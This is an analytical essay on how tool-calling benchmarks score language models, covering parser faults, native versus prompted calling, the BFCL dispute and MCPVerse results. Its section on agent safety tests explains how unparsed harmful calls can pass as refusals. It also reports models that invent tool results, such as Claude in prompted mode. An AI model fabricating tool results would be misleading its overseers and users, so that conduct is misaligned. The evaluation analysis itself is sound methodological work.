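Even a long list of formats leaves some replies that no rule can parse. Zhou and colleagues class these as "omitted" calls, together with replies in which the model didn't attempt a call. After a simulated tool error, their baseline model failed 808 items, and 47% of the failures were omitted calls. A version trained on altered questions failed 702, with 34% omitted. The researchers attribute the improvement to the trained model giving up less often and retrying more. The typical replies support this, since many apologise and suggest trying again later. But a retry in an unlisted format also counts as omitted, so the percentages may slightly misstate how often each model gave up.

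### Tool names from unfinished reasoning

Tolerant parsing can also record errors that the model didn't make. *Tool Calling is Linearly Readable and Steerable in Language Models* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examines whether a model's internal activations reveal which tool it is about to choose, and whether they can warn of a wrong choice. To test the warnings, the researchers had to establish which calls were wrong. They ran each model on 500 questions from the Berkeley Function-Calling Leaderboard (BFCL), a widely used benchmark, and limited each output to 200 tokens.

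The token limit was too low for Qwen 3 4B, which reasons before it answers. In 352 of the 500 outputs, the model was still reasoning when it ran out of tokens. The parser searched the reasoning anyway. If it found the names of several tools, it returned whichever came first in the question's tool list. A model that considered a tool and rejected it could therefore be scored as if it had called it.

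The submitted version of the paper reported 61 wrong calls for Qwen 3 4B, and all 61 came from these unfinished outputs. The parser must have either counted the other 291 as correct or found no tool name in them. Its guesses could therefore have added false successes as well as false errors.

Wu and colleagues corrected the rule in a revised version. Reasoning that never ends now counts as no call. Otherwise the parser takes the name in the JSON field. If there is none, it takes a name that opens the answer, and failing that, the first tool name in the text. They also raised the limit to 1,024 tokens and ran the model again. It completed 377 calls, three of which were wrong. Three errors were too few to test the warnings, so the researchers removed Qwen 3 4B from that analysis. Their experiments on switching a model from one tool to another were unaffected, because those prompts open the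 call and the model then writes the tool's name.

The other models changed less. Correcting the treatment of answers that name several tools altered ten calls for Llama 3.1 8B, three for Gemma 3 12B and one for Gemma 3 4B. Ten is still a lot for Llama 3.1 8B, which has only ten errors in the analysis.

Another of the study's tests suggests a way to spot this kind of fault. On MetaTool, a benchmark that offers ten similar tools in shuffled order, 296 of Qwen 3 4B's 405 wrong answers (73%) were the first tool on the list. Random mistakes would land there about a tenth of the time. A model can be truly biased toward the first option, but a pattern this strong is a good reason to read some of the raw outputs.

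The study's original parser also accepted a tool's name anywhere in the text, so a sentence that mentioned a tool could count as a call. The researchers therefore treat the scores of models without instruction training as upper bounds, because these models often ramble instead of answering.

### The case for a strict trigger

Errors like these are a reason to use a simple rule for detecting tool calls. *ASA* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), which presents a way to adjust a model's activations so that it calls tools when it should, counts a call as triggered only if one exact opening tag appears in the output. Separate checks then test whether the content is valid JSON, whether the tool exists and whether the arguments are present and well formed.

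The reason given for strict scoring is that deployed software is strict too. One wrong character near the start can stop a parser from recognising a call. Invalid JSON, an unknown tool name or a missing argument also causes a failure in a real system, so an evaluation that ignored these errors would overstate the performance users get. A strict rule is also easy to reproduce, and it avoids repairs that help some models more than others.

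This is convincing when the test uses the same format and parser as the product. Otherwise, strict scoring measures compatibility with the test's format and parser as well as ability. A model that wrote perfect calls but used a different tag would score zero under the ASA rule.

This objection applies to the paper's main observation. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, a simple classifier could tell from the activations, almost without error, whether a request needed a tool, yet the model triggered a call on only 11% of the requests that needed one. Wang and colleagues call this the "Lazy Agent" failure, in which the model recognises the need for a tool but does not act on it. They may well be right, but the trigger rate counts only calls that use one tag, so it cannot distinguish a model that answered directly from one that attempted a call in another format. Telling the two apart would require reading the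 replies counted as missed calls.

The rule is also less strict than it looks, because it counts the tag as a trigger whatever follows. The choice of measure therefore affects which method looks better. The F1 score for triggering combines the share of needed calls that the model made with the share of its calls that were needed. A version of the model fine-tuned with LoRA, a method of further training that uses little compute, scored 0.57, and the activation method scored 0.50. But only 22% of the LoRA version's triggered calls had both a valid format and a valid tool name, compared with 69% for the activation method.

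When a test consists of single questions, an evaluator can save the raw replies and score them under both rules. The difference between the two scores shows how much the result depends on format. This works less well for longer tasks, because once a leaked call has ended an episode, reparsing the replies can't recover the steps the model would have taken next.

### When the right answer is no call

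No-call items test whether a model avoids calling a tool when it shouldn't. Without them, a model that calls a tool for every question would do well. But the harness records the same result whether the model made no call or a broken parser missed one.

If a test has 70 items that need a call and 30 that don't, a model whose calls never parse gets all 70 wrong and all 30 right. It scores 30% overall and 100% on restraint. If the benchmark averages the two categories equally, the model's overall score rises to 50%.

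Partial leakage is harder to notice. The table shows a model that would get 80% of the call items and 70% of the no-call items right with a working parser. The table assumes that good and bad calls are equally likely to leak.

| Calls that leak | Call items right (of 70) | No-call items right (of 30) | Overall score | Restraint score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 56 | 21 | 77% | 70% |
| Half | 28 | 25.5 | 53.5% | 85% |
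| All | 0 | 30 | 30% | 100% |

The model calls its tools somewhat too often, but the server hides half of those calls. An evaluator who saw only the middle row might therefore conclude that the model calls them too rarely and should be prompted to use them more.

The ASA results contain a real example. When Wang and colleagues removed the system prompt, Qwen2.5-1.5B made no tool calls, so its rate of false alarms fell from 15% to zero. The published figures imply that half the test requests need a tool. A model that never calls one would therefore get 50% right, slightly more than the 48% Qwen2.5-1.5B scored with its ordinary prompt. The researchers use F1 as their main measure, which avoids this problem because a model that makes no correct calls scores zero.

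Measures of robustness have a similar weakness. AGIBenchmark compares each model's results on ordinary tasks with its results when a correction arrives partway through. Eleven of the fifteen models did worse with corrections. L14's score did not change, because it had no successes to lose. In 16 of its 24 episodes with a planned correction, it did not get far enough to receive it. Leaving L14 out raises the average drop only from 8.9 to 9.5 percentage points, but readers could mistake its unchanged score for stability in a table of individual models.

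Tolerant parsing can instead lower the score on items where the model should not call a tool. If a model correctly answers, "I don't need `get_current_weather` for this," a parser that searches for tool names will record a call, and the grader will mark the reply wrong.

### Refusals that are not refusals

Many safety tests for agents resemble no-call items. The evaluator gives the model a harmful request, or a task with a forbidden shortcut, and checks whether it takes the harmful action. If the harness counts only completed tool calls, a harmful call that fails to parse can look like a refusal.

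Suppose a model receives 100 harmful requests, refuses 60 and writes a harmful call for the other 40. If a quarter of those calls leak, the harness records 30 harmful actions and the evaluator reports a refusal rate of 70%. If none of the calls parse, the reported rate is 100%.

The leaked calls did no harm in that test, so the result may be accurate for that exact system. But it is misleading as a description of the model, and it may not last. An update to the server's parser, like NVIDIA's fixes for Kimi K2.6, could raise the number of harmful actions from 30 to 40, and the model would seem more dangerous even though only the parser had changed.

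AGIBenchmark has a mild version of this problem. Besides goals, it scores process constraints, such as not acting on an expense report that the company has already reimbursed. Zhu and colleagues point out that these are task rules, not a security test, but the scoring works the same way. The constraints forbid certain actions, so a model that does almost nothing satisfies them. L14 scored 1.00 on the constraints, while Gemma 4 31B, which reached 22 of the 24 goals, scored 0.95. Like L14, L05 and L15 reached no goals under ordinary conditions, but more of their calls went through, and they scored 0.71 and 0.76.

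The benchmark guards against this with a joint score, which requires a model to reach the goal, respect the constraints and support its report with evidence. On that measure, L14 falls to zero and Gemma 4 31B scores 0.88. A safety test can do something similar by including harmless tasks that need the same tools. If a model fails those too, its refusals are little evidence that it is safe.

When the safe behaviour is itself a tool call, a leak makes a model look careless. In some AGIBenchmark episodes, a tool gives an unclear reply about whether an operation, such as a refund, has taken effect. A careful agent checks before it tries again. In 235 of the 310 episodes with such a reply, the agent neither completed a suitable check nor repeated the operation. Leaked calls could explain some of these cases, but not many, because a leak would have ended the episode with a text reply. Only 20 of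 the 235 ended that way, and in 214 the model went on to submit its work.

Tolerant scoring creates false alarms in safety tests. A model may name a dangerous tool in its reasoning before deciding against using it, or in its refusal. A parser like the one that misread Qwen 3 4B's unfinished reasoning could report either mention as a harmful call.

These errors also make it risky to compare a model's safety in native and prompted mode. In the example above, the model writes 40 harmful calls. If a quarter of them leak in native mode and the extractor finds all of them in prompted mode, the evaluator will report 30 harmful actions in native mode and 40 in prompted mode. The model would appear ten percentage points safer in native mode, although it made the same decisions in both.

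## What do benchmarks mean by "native" and "prompted"?

The Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL) labels each result "FC", for native function calling, or "Prompt". Some benchmarks use native calls for every model, some make an exception where an API doesn't support them, and some never ask the model to write a call. Two scores labeled "native" can therefore come from quite different procedures.

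### What BFCL tests

Researchers at UC Berkeley opened the leaderboard in February 2024. It began with single questions written by experts (the "non-live" questions). Later versions added "live" questions contributed by users and companies, then multi-turn conversations. Version 4, announced in July 2025, added web search and memory management, according to *Gorilla*, G-REPA's copy of the project's front page. *The Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL)* (Patil, Mao and colleagues, 2025) reports that the best models do well on single questions but still struggle with memory and long tasks.

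EvalScope is a separate toolkit that can run the benchmark. Its documentation page *BFCL-v4* lists 5,106 items, and a companion page, *bfcl v4*, gives the formula for the total.

| Part | Items | Weight in the total | What the model has to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-live | 1,150 | 10% | Answer an expert's question with one or more calls |
| Live | 1,351 | 10% | Do the same for contributed questions |
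| Hallucination | 1,124 | 10% | Avoid calling a function that cannot help |
| Multi-turn | 800 | 30% | Carry out requests over several turns, sometimes with a function or a detail missing |
| Agentic | 665 | 40% | Search the web, or store and retrieve information |

Another 16 items, on recognising when a function is relevant, do not count.

The hallucination part consists of items where the model should not make a call. In one of them, the user asks for the area of a triangle with a base of 10 metres and a height of 5, but the only available function calculates body mass index. As Ross and colleagues note, BFCL checks only whether the model made a call, so a model whose calls never parse would receive the full 10% for this part.

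### How BFCL checks a call

For the non-live and live questions, BFCL compares the model's call with a reference answer using an abstract syntax tree, the structure a program builds when it reads code. The tree stores the function's name separately from each argument and its value. Because BFCL compares structures instead of text, spacing, quotation marks and the order of named arguments don't affect the result. The check doesn't need a second model as a judge and gives the same result every time. *Notation Matters* (2026), a study of data formats for tools, counts this as the check's main advantage.

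One of BFCL's questions asks for details of Liverpool F.C.'s last game, including statistics. A correct answer is:

```python
soccer.get_last_match(team_name="Liverpool F.C.", include_stats=True)
```

*BFCL Practical Guide* (2026), an AI-generated walkthrough of the benchmark, lists the steps of the comparison. The function's name must match. The call must include every required argument, here `team_name`, and no arguments that the schema doesn't define. Each value must have the right type, so the text `"True"` would fail where the schema requires a boolean, although a whole number can stand in for a decimal. Finally, the values must match, but the check ignores spaces and common punctuation in text, so "Liverpool FC" should pass.

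Some providers' APIs do not accept a full stop in a function's name, so in native mode the model receives and calls `soccer_get_last_match`, with an underscore in place of the full stop. The scorer treats this name and the original as the same.

This tolerance applies only once BFCL has a call to compare. Before that, a handler, which is code written for a particular model or API, has to convert the reply into a standard form. *Attributing Structured-Output Gains in Function Calling* (2026) shows how much this step can matter. In its setup, which used JSON output with BFCL's version 2 questions, the scorer looked for the function under the key `name`. If a model wrote `function` or `function_name` instead, the scorer marked the call wrong even when the function and every argument were right.

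For multi-turn tasks, BFCL runs the calls in a simulated system and checks the resulting state, because there may be several valid ways to reach it. The syntax tree check determines only a fifth of the version 4 total, a smaller share than in older versions, so a mode that changes single-call results may barely change that total.

### The two labels

Gorilla's *Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL)*, the documentation for the March 2026 release, marks native runs of hosted models with the suffix `-FC`, as in `gpt-4o-2024-11-20-FC`. For these runs, BFCL uses the API's `tools` argument and the tool field. For a Prompt run, it puts the schemas in the system prompt and asks for a list of Python-style calls. Many models appear on the leaderboard under both labels.

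An FC score reflects the limits of the provider's interface as well as the model's ability. In *Why Does Function Calling Lower Model Accuracy on Berkeley Leaderboard?*, a discussion on the project's site, a user asked why a GPT-4 model did worse with native calls. The reply was that some models' native interfaces could not return several calls at once, although the same models could write several when prompted to. A low FC score on questions that require several calls is accurate for a customer using such an interface, but it is little evidence of how well the model can plan those calls.

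A Prompt score depends on the particular prompt. Version 4 includes a format sensitivity test, which measures how much a model's results change with the format of the prompt and of the calls it requests. For example, *Notation Matters* altered BFCL's Prompt pipeline to present the schemas in a different notation, explain that notation, and require the calls in it too. The whole reply had to be a valid document in that notation. Evaluators can make such changes only in Prompt mode, because the provider chooses the format in FC mode.

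Format sensitivity does not count towards the total. None of the five parts in EvalScope's formula includes it, and the *BFCL Practical Guide* describes it as a separate, unscored measure. A model that can write calls only in BFCL's default format could have the same total as one that can write them in any format.

### The dispute over open-weight models

On December 30, 2024, a BFCL user, Aktsvigun (2024), in *[BFCL] Bug with open-source models*, pointed out that the benchmark never sent the `tools` argument when it ran open-weight models, even for entries labelled FC. It put the schemas in the prompt in both modes. As evidence that this hurt performance, the user cited the leaderboard at the time, where Llama-3.1-70B ranked 30th under Prompt and 76th under FC, one place below the much smaller Llama-3.1-8B. GPT-4o, for which BFCL did use the argument, ranked slightly higher under FC than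 under Prompt.

The user also posted the two prompts that BFCL had built for the Liverpool question. They differ in more than format:

| | Llama 3.1, FC | Llama 3.1, Prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Place of the instructions | User's message, before the question | System message |
| Requested form of the answer | `{"name": "soccer.get_last_match", "parameters": {"team_name": "Liverpool F.C.", "include_stats": true}}` | `[soccer.get_last_match(team_name="Liverpool F.C.", include_stats=True)]` |
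| Number of calls | Asks for "a JSON for a function call" | Allows a list of calls |
| If no function fits | No instruction | Tells the model to point this out |

Huanzhi Mao, a maintainer of BFCL and an author of its paper, replied that the design was deliberate. A server such as vLLM has two endpoints. At the chat completion endpoint, the evaluator sends messages and tools separately, and the server combines them using the model's chat template. At the completion endpoint, the evaluator applies the template and sends one finished string. BFCL used the completion endpoint because it gave the team full control over the model's input. Mao argued that if the string was right, the output would be exactly the same as with the chat completion endpoint. He added that the FC prompt had the same structure as the example in Meta's documentation for Llama 3.1.

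Mao also disputed the assumption that native calls should always score higher. OpenAI's o1, a hosted model, ranked 6th under Prompt and 36th under FC. He had noticed that Llama's FC answers often contained values of the wrong type, such as text in place of a whole number. The syntax-tree check rejects such values.

The user then ran Llama-3.1-8B again through the chat completion endpoint with the `tools` argument and compared the results with the leaderboard's FC entry for the same model. At the time, BFCL had executed categories, in which the benchmark ran the call and compared the result with the expected one.

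| Category | Leaderboard, completion endpoint | User's run, chat completion endpoint |
|---|---|---|
| Choose among several functions, syntax tree | 54% | 64% |
| Several calls at once, syntax tree | 48.5% | 60% |
| Both together, syntax tree | 34.5% | 47% |
| One call, executed | 58.7% | 58.4% |
| Choose among several functions, executed | 58% | 84% |
| Several calls at once, executed | 54% | 74% |
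| Both together, executed | 30% | 40% |

Mao questioned these figures because they were far below the leaderboard's Prompt results for the model. Aktsvigun explained that the comparison was with the FC entry. As of April 2025, nobody had replied to this explanation and the issue was still open.

#### What each side established

The user was right about the facts. Mao confirmed that BFCL did not use the `tools` argument for these models, and in the posted prompts, FC and Prompt differed mainly in wording and requested format. "FC" therefore did not mean the same thing for Llama as for GPT-4o.

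The rankings are much weaker evidence of a bug. A model can do worse with its official format than with one described in a good prompt, and o1 did so even though the benchmark used the `tools` argument. The wording of Llama's FC prompt, which is unrelated to endpoints, may also have cost it points in the categories that need several calls. Llama was asked for "a JSON for a function call", but the example that Mao posted needs two calls, because it involves calculating an electromagnetic force over 4 seconds and then again over 10.

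Mao was right that a model can have tools even when the request omits the `tools` argument, since the model reads the schemas as text whether or not the server inserts them. Building that text outside the server can be safer, as it was when vLLM mishandled Kimi K2's template.

But his claim of equivalence depends on the two strings being identical, and a resemblance to Meta's example doesn't prove that they are. Even identical output could earn different scores, because different code extracts the calls at each endpoint. The chat completion endpoint uses the server's parser, which may convert or discard a badly formed value, while the completion endpoint leaves extraction to BFCL's handler.

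The rerun is therefore the most interesting evidence in the thread. It compares two versions of FC, and six of the seven categories rose by 10 points or more. Three of them have 200 items each in the current benchmark, so chance is unlikely to explain the whole pattern. But the user was not sure they had adapted every part of the benchmark correctly, and a change to the extraction code or the settings could have raised the scores. Printing the final prompt from both routes and comparing the raw replies to a few questions would have settled most of this. BFCL's template would have been a plausible cause if the prompts differed, whereas the cause would have been in extraction if both the prompts and the replies matched.

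I think the evidence supports the maintainers' view that the procedure was legitimate, but it also supports the user's view that the name hid a difference, which may have been worth 10 points or more.

#### One label, two procedures

| Entry | Who turns the schemas into a prompt | Who extracts the call |
|---|---|---|
| Hosted model, FC | The provider, out of sight | The provider |
| Open-weight model, FC, in BFCL's December 2024 runs | BFCL, following the developer's template | BFCL |
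| Any model, Prompt | BFCL, with its own instructions | BFCL |

Open-weight FC uses the model's trained format but has no provider parser or tool field. The output is only text, so a call cannot leak from one field to another. The score measures how well the model writes calls in its own format, provided BFCL reproduced that format correctly. For a hosted model, the score also reflects the provider's template, parser and any safeguards, such as the component in Moonshot's API that blocks unavailable tools.

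Other evaluators may run BFCL differently, by pointing its handler for OpenAI-compatible APIs at a server running an open model. The run then uses the `tools` argument and the server's parser. EvalScope controls the choice between native and prompted calling with a single setting, `is_fc_model`, which is on by default. A published "BFCL, FC" score for an open model therefore needs a note on who ran it and how.

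### How other benchmarks handle it

*MCP-Atlas* (Bandi, Dumitru and colleagues, 2026) tests models on 1,000 tasks with 220 tools. It connects to the tools through the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for linking models to software. The evaluation gave all 20 models the same task prompt, tools, call budget and scoring rules. Only the adapter, the code that connects the benchmark to an API, varied by provider, because their native interfaces differ. The evaluation allowed no retries, examples or extra instructions designed for a particular model.

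This treats native calling as part of the product under test, which is reasonable for a reader choosing an API to buy. It also avoids a prompt format that might suit some models better than others. Conditions still differ, because each provider turns the tools into a different prompt. For the open models in the ranking, such as GLM-5.1 and Kimi K2.5, the result can also depend on which company hosted them. MCP-Atlas grades the facts in the final answer, not the form of the calls, so a formatting fault would show up only as missing evidence. OpenAI's o3 Pro made no calls at all in about 40% of its failed tasks. Bandi and colleagues attribute this to how the model decides when to use tools, which seems likely for a model on its developer's own API. For an open model on an unfamiliar host, the same figure could reflect a formatting fault, so the raw output would need checking.

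*ToolComp* (Nath, Raja and colleagues, 2025) tested 16 models on 485 questions that require a chain of tool calls. Fifteen of the models used native calls. OpenAI's o1-preview accepted neither tool definitions nor a system prompt through its API, so *ToolComp* put instructions for ReAct-style text calls in front of the user's question.

The exception, o1-preview, ranked first with 61.8%, against 58.7% for the best version of GPT-4o. The margins of error are over four points on each side, so the order of the two is uncertain. There is also no native o1-preview result to show whether the text format helped or hurt. ToolComp usefully marks the exception in the results table itself, where it also notes that the Llama models sometimes called tools in the wrong format and that constrained decoding could improve their scores.

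When2Call uses each model's preferred syntax, but its main test compares the probabilities of prewritten replies instead of having the model generate one. Ross and colleagues write four possible replies to each question: a direct answer, a tool call, a request for more information and a statement that the model can't help. The reply the model gives the highest probability counts as its choice. The tool call has to be in the model's own syntax because an unfamiliar format would lower its probability, even if the model would otherwise choose the tool. With no generated reply, there is nothing to parse and no call can leak, so this is the least exposed of these benchmarks to serving faults. It also means the scores can't show whether the model would produce a working call. Closed models don't provide the probabilities this test needs, so a separate version has another model judge their written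 replies.

The benchmarks differ in which models they treat as having a native format. BFCL treated the example in Meta's documentation as Llama 3.1's official format and labelled the result FC, whereas Ross and colleagues used their generic prompt for the 8B model.

#### Inspect's emulation option

Inspect is an evaluation framework from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. Inspect uses native calls where it can, but has a setting, `emulate_tools`, for APIs that lack them. UK AISI's *Model Providers*, the framework's guide as of November 2026, explains that with this setting on, Inspect writes the schemas inside one XML tag and prompts the model to put its calls inside another. According to the guide, results vary with the model and the complexity of the schemas, so evaluators should check for native support before turning emulation on.

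For Llama models on Microsoft's Azure AI service, emulation is on by default. On Together AI, Ollama and several other services, the evaluator has to request it. Two people could run the same Llama model on the same task in Inspect with default settings and still test it in different modes because they chose different hosts.

Inspect also adjusts native runs in ways that readers can't see from the label. In its general connection to OpenAI-compatible APIs, it marks tool schemas as strict unless the evaluator turns this off, which can switch on constrained decoding. When Google's Gemini models return a malformed call, Inspect sends a correction and tries again. Through LiteLLM, a proxy that passes requests to many providers, it retries up to three times, and if the model was free to choose whether to call a tool, the retry requires a call. LiteLLM reports these failures as ordinary finished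 answers, so Inspect has to detect them from their content, such as a function call written as code. The log records the number of attempts. Retrying makes the test of Gemini's ability fairer, but MCP-Atlas rules out retries of this kind, and a Gemini score obtained with them is not directly comparable with one obtained without.

A familiar benchmark name can also refer to a smaller test. According to Inspect Evals' *BFCL*, the framework's version of the benchmark covers only `exec_simple`, a set of single calls. That set does not appear among the scored parts of BFCL version 4.

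### What a label should state

Suppose two evaluators each report a result for "Llama 3.1 8B, BFCL, native". Both labels could be accurate for the following runs, which are invented but use only options described above:

| What to state | Run A | Run B |
|---|---|---|
| How the tools reached the model | Evaluator filled in Meta's published template | `tools` argument |
| Server | vLLM, completion endpoint | A hosting company's API |
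| How calls were extracted | Evaluator's code, JSON only | The host's parser |
| Constrained decoding | Off | On |
| Retries after a malformed call | None | Up to three |
| Test items | All scored parts of version 4 | `exec_simple` |

A difference between these scores could come from any row. The label should also include the version of the server software or, for a hosted API, the date of the run.

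If an evaluator tried both modes, the label should say which one produced the published score. *Benchmarking EngGPT2-16B-A3B against Comparable Italian and International Open-source LLMs* (2026) ran BFCL in both modes for every model that supported native calls and reported the better result. Some small Llama models did better when prompted, so this policy avoids penalizing them for a weak native format. However, it also gives every model with native support two chances at a good score, while other models get one. If both modes had a true accuracy of 60%, and each measured score varied independently around it with a standard deviation of two points, the better of the two would average about 61.1%. Publishing both scores avoids this small bias and lets readers choose the one that matches their own use.

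Naming who wrote the final prompt and who extracted the calls is more useful than writing "native" or "prompted", even when there is room for only a few words. "Meta's template, parsed by BFCL" is barely longer than "native function calling", and readers would have learned from it the answer to the question that started the dispute.

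## How much do scores change when the same model is run both ways?

Switching a model from native to prompted calls can change its score by less than one point or by more than 40. In published comparisons, native calls tend to score higher when a task involves many tools or many turns. With a few tools and a single question, the difference is often small, and prompted calls sometimes score higher. Some of the largest gaps are partly due to parser faults or mistakes in the published tables.

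### A few tools or more than 200

The clearest evidence on how the number of tools affects the difference between modes comes from MCPVerse, whose 250 tasks use real software to look up flights, search for papers, query databases or edit files. In 2025, Lei and colleagues ran ten models in both modes with an "Oracle" toolset, which contains only the tools annotators chose for each task. They also ran six of those models in both modes with a "Standard" toolset of more than 220 tools, whose schemas take up about 44,000 tokens.

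MCPVerse scores outcomes. A judge model compares written answers with a reference, and scripts check any changes to files, so an unusual call doesn't lower the score as long as the harness can run it. For the prompted runs, a system prompt listed the schemas and included instructions to write calls as a JSON list with no other text and not to make up tool results. The harness would supply those results between a pair of tags.

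The table shows success rates in percent. Changes are in percentage points, calculated before rounding, and a dash marks a missing score.

| Model | Oracle, native | Oracle, prompted | Change | Standard, native | Standard, prompted | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude-4-Sonnet | 62.3 | 35.6 | −26.7 | 62.4 | 15.1 | −47.3 |
| DeepSeek-V3-0324 | 46.8 | 45.8 | −1.0 | 32.2 | 24.9 | −7.3 |
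| DeepSeek-V3.1-Terminus | 56.6 | 55.1 | −1.6 | 52.1 | 41.4 | −10.7 |
| Qwen3-235B-2507 | 44.8 | 49.7 | +4.8 | 53.2 | 38.0 | −15.2 |
| Qwen3-235B-A22B | 42.1 | 45.5 | +3.4 | 37.7 | 26.9 | −10.8 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 27.7 | 28.9 | +1.2 | 18.9 | 20.7 | +1.8 |
| GPT-4o | 42.1 | 42.4 | +0.3 | – | 31.4 | – |
| GPT-5 | 68.1 | 68.3 | +0.2 | – | 23.4 | – |
| Kimi-K2-0711 | 59.4 | 60.6 | +1.2 | – | 16.3 | – |
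| GLM-4.5 | 55.0 | 52.7 | −2.3 | 59.1 | – | – |

Claude-4-Sonnet lost almost half its score with the Oracle toolset and three quarters with the Standard one when it was switched from native to prompt-based tool calling. Lei and colleagues report a hallucination rate above 70% in the prompted runs, where Claude often invented tool results despite being told not to. They blame a mismatch between the prompt's format and the one Claude learned in training.

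The harness may have made this worse. In native mode, a reply normally ends after the call, so the model can't write the result itself. In prompted mode, the model can keep writing unless the evaluator ends generation at the tag for tool results. If Claude invented results in the same reply as its calls, stopping there would have prevented many of them.

The other nine models barely changed with the Oracle toolset, and six of them did slightly better when prompted. With 250 tasks, a score near 50% has a standard error of about three points, so most of these differences could be due to chance. But with the Standard toolset, five of the six models with both scores lost at least seven points when prompted, the exception being Qwen3-30B-A3B, the weakest of the six.

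The effect of prompting depends on the number of tools. For DeepSeek-V3.1-Terminus, prompting lowers the score by 1.6 points with the Oracle toolset and by 10.7 with the larger Standard one. Adding tools lowers the score by 4.5 points in native mode and by 13.6 in prompted mode. If the two effects simply added up, the prompted Standard score would be the native Oracle score of 56.6 minus 1.6 and 4.5, or 50.5. It was 41.4, about nine points lower.

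For Qwen3-235B-2507, the larger toolset raises the native score by 8.4 points but lowers the prompted score by 11.7. Lei and colleagues argue that a large toolset helps models built for agent work because they can find another route when the expected one fails. In one of their examples, an authentication error blocked Claude's first approach, so it finished the task with a general tool for fetching web pages. But the benefit appears only in native mode. Claude's native score was the same with both toolsets, while its prompted score was 20 points lower with the larger one.

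The layout of the prompt may be part of the reason. MCPVerse puts its format rules before the schemas, so with the Standard toolset, about 44,000 tokens of schemas separate the rules from the user's question. A model in native mode doesn't depend on those rules, because it learned the format in training.

### A ranking that mixes modes

In MCPVerse's main results, GPT-5 falls from 68.1 with the Oracle toolset to 23.4 with the larger Standard one, and from first place to tenth of twelve. GPT-5 called tools natively in the first run but through prompts in the second because, according to Lei and colleagues, the API accepted at most 128 tools. The drop therefore does not by itself show that GPT-5 copes badly with many tools.

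The available scores don't show how much of the 45-point drop comes from the mode and how much from the extra tools, because the API ruled out the native run with the Standard toolset that would separate them. GPT-5 lost nothing from prompting with the Oracle toolset, but the mode could still have lowered its score with more tools, since DeepSeek-V3.1-Terminus lost very little from prompting with few tools and much more with many. If GPT-5 had scored 60 natively with the Standard toolset, the extra tools would account for 8 points of the drop and the mode for 37.

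Kimi K2 fell just as sharply, from 59.4 to 16.3, after the same switch. Claude's native score ranked first with the Standard toolset, but its prompted score of 15.1 would have put it last.

Lei and colleagues mark the prompted scores with asterisks and say that prompting probably explains the steepest drops. But mixing native and prompted scores also affects another of their conclusions. They tested four models with a search step that selected five tool servers for each task, and concluded that this did consistently worse than the Oracle and Standard toolsets. GPT-5 is an exception, scoring 45.0 with the search step, nearly twice its Standard score. That score has no asterisk, so it is presumably native.

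The tables also contain some apparent mistakes:

- GPT-4o's prompted scores with the Standard toolset and Gemini 2.5 Pro's with all 552 tools are identical at every difficulty level. A separate table of scores from two judge models supports GPT-4o's figures, so Gemini's row is probably the copy. That leaves no reliable prompted score for Gemini.
- In the comparison with the search step, Claude's Oracle and Standard scores are 44.8 and 53.2. These are Qwen3-235B-2507's figures. Claude's were 62.3 and 62.4.
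- An arrow marks Qwen3-235B-A22B's change from 42.1 to 45.5 as a fall.
- The text gives GPT-5 a limit of 128 tools, but the main table lists no limit that would affect it.
- The main table lists a 128-tool limit for the DeepSeek models, yet gives them native scores with more than 220 tools.

The last of these makes the DeepSeek example less certain, although a different hosting company could explain it. Qwen3-235B-2507 has no listed limit and shows a larger interaction, so the general finding doesn't depend on DeepSeek.

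When a table mixes native and prompted scores, the mode can also change along with the model version. *Bielik 11B v2 Technical Report* (2025), on a Polish language model, lists BFCL results for version 2.3 with prompted calls and version 2.5 with native calls. The report describes the native support as progress, but the effect of the mode can't be separated from the effect of the new version using these scores.

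### When prompting wins

Several BFCL results favour prompting. In *Why Does Function Calling Lower Model Accuracy on Berkeley Leaderboard?*, a user cited GPT-4-1106-Preview, which scored 85.65% with prompting and 79.65% with native tool calling. OpenAI's o1 ranked 30 places higher when prompted, as noted in the dispute over open-weight models. These results come from old models and an old version of the benchmark, but newer tests have found similar cases.

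Sassella, Chizzola and colleagues ran version 3 of BFCL on 16 models in *Benchmarking EngGPT2-16B-A3B against Comparable Italian & International Open-source LLMs* (2026). They served most of the open models with vLLM and used its parsers for native calls. Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 3.2 3B did better "across the board" when prompted than with native calls, and their prompted scores were 54.2% and 45.3% overall. The results table omits their native scores, so readers can't tell how large the advantage was.

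Google's Gemma 3 models also appear with prompted scores, but for a different reason. vLLM's parser could not read their output, so prompting was the only usable method.

GPT-5 nano is more informative because the table includes both modes:

| Part of BFCL | Native | Prompted |
|---|---|---|
| Non-live single questions | 65.4% | 76.7% |
| Live single questions | 66.8% | 63.6% |
| Multi-turn tasks | 37.0% | 0.8% |
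| Hallucination (the model should make no call) | 88.5% | 45.4% |
| Average | 64.4% | 46.6% |

Prompting scored 11 points higher than native tool calling on the non-live questions but 18 points lower overall. The paper's text says prompting also scored higher on the live questions, but its table shows the reverse. A benchmark with only expert-written single questions would have favoured prompting, while one with only multi-turn tasks would have made GPT-5 nano look almost unable to use tools when prompted.

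Sassella and colleagues read the raw replies to find out why native mode did worse on the non-live questions. GPT-5 nano seemed to be solving simple maths problems without calling a tool, and BFCL marks an answer without a call as wrong even if the answer is correct. BFCL's standard prompt discourages such answers by telling the model that it "will need to make one or more function/tool calls". That sentence may also have made the model more likely to call tools it didn't need, which could explain part of the drop on the hallucination items, where it made a call more than half the time when it shouldn't have.

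None of the ten models with a prompted score got more than 7.4% of the multi-turn tasks right, while Qwen3-8B reached 30.8% in native mode and gpt-oss-20b reached 26.5%. Many of the prompted models were weak to begin with, but GPT-5 nano's scores in the two modes suggest that the mode matters too. A model that has to follow a written format for a whole conversation has many more chances to break it.

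### Reporting the better of two runs

Sassella and colleagues' policy of keeping the higher of two scores biases the result upward by at most about 0.56 (1/√π) times a score's standard error. The overall scores have standard errors of about 0.7 points, so the bias is at most about 0.4 points. It is smaller if one mode is truly better, because chance then has less influence on which score is higher. It is also smaller because both runs use the same questions, so their errors are partly shared.

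The bias grows if an evaluator chooses the better mode separately for each part of the benchmark. For GPT-5 nano, combining the prompted score on the non-live questions with the native scores elsewhere would give an average of 67.3%, almost three points above its native average. No single configuration achieved that score. Sassella and colleagues avoided this problem by reporting GPT-5 nano's complete results for each mode in separate rows.

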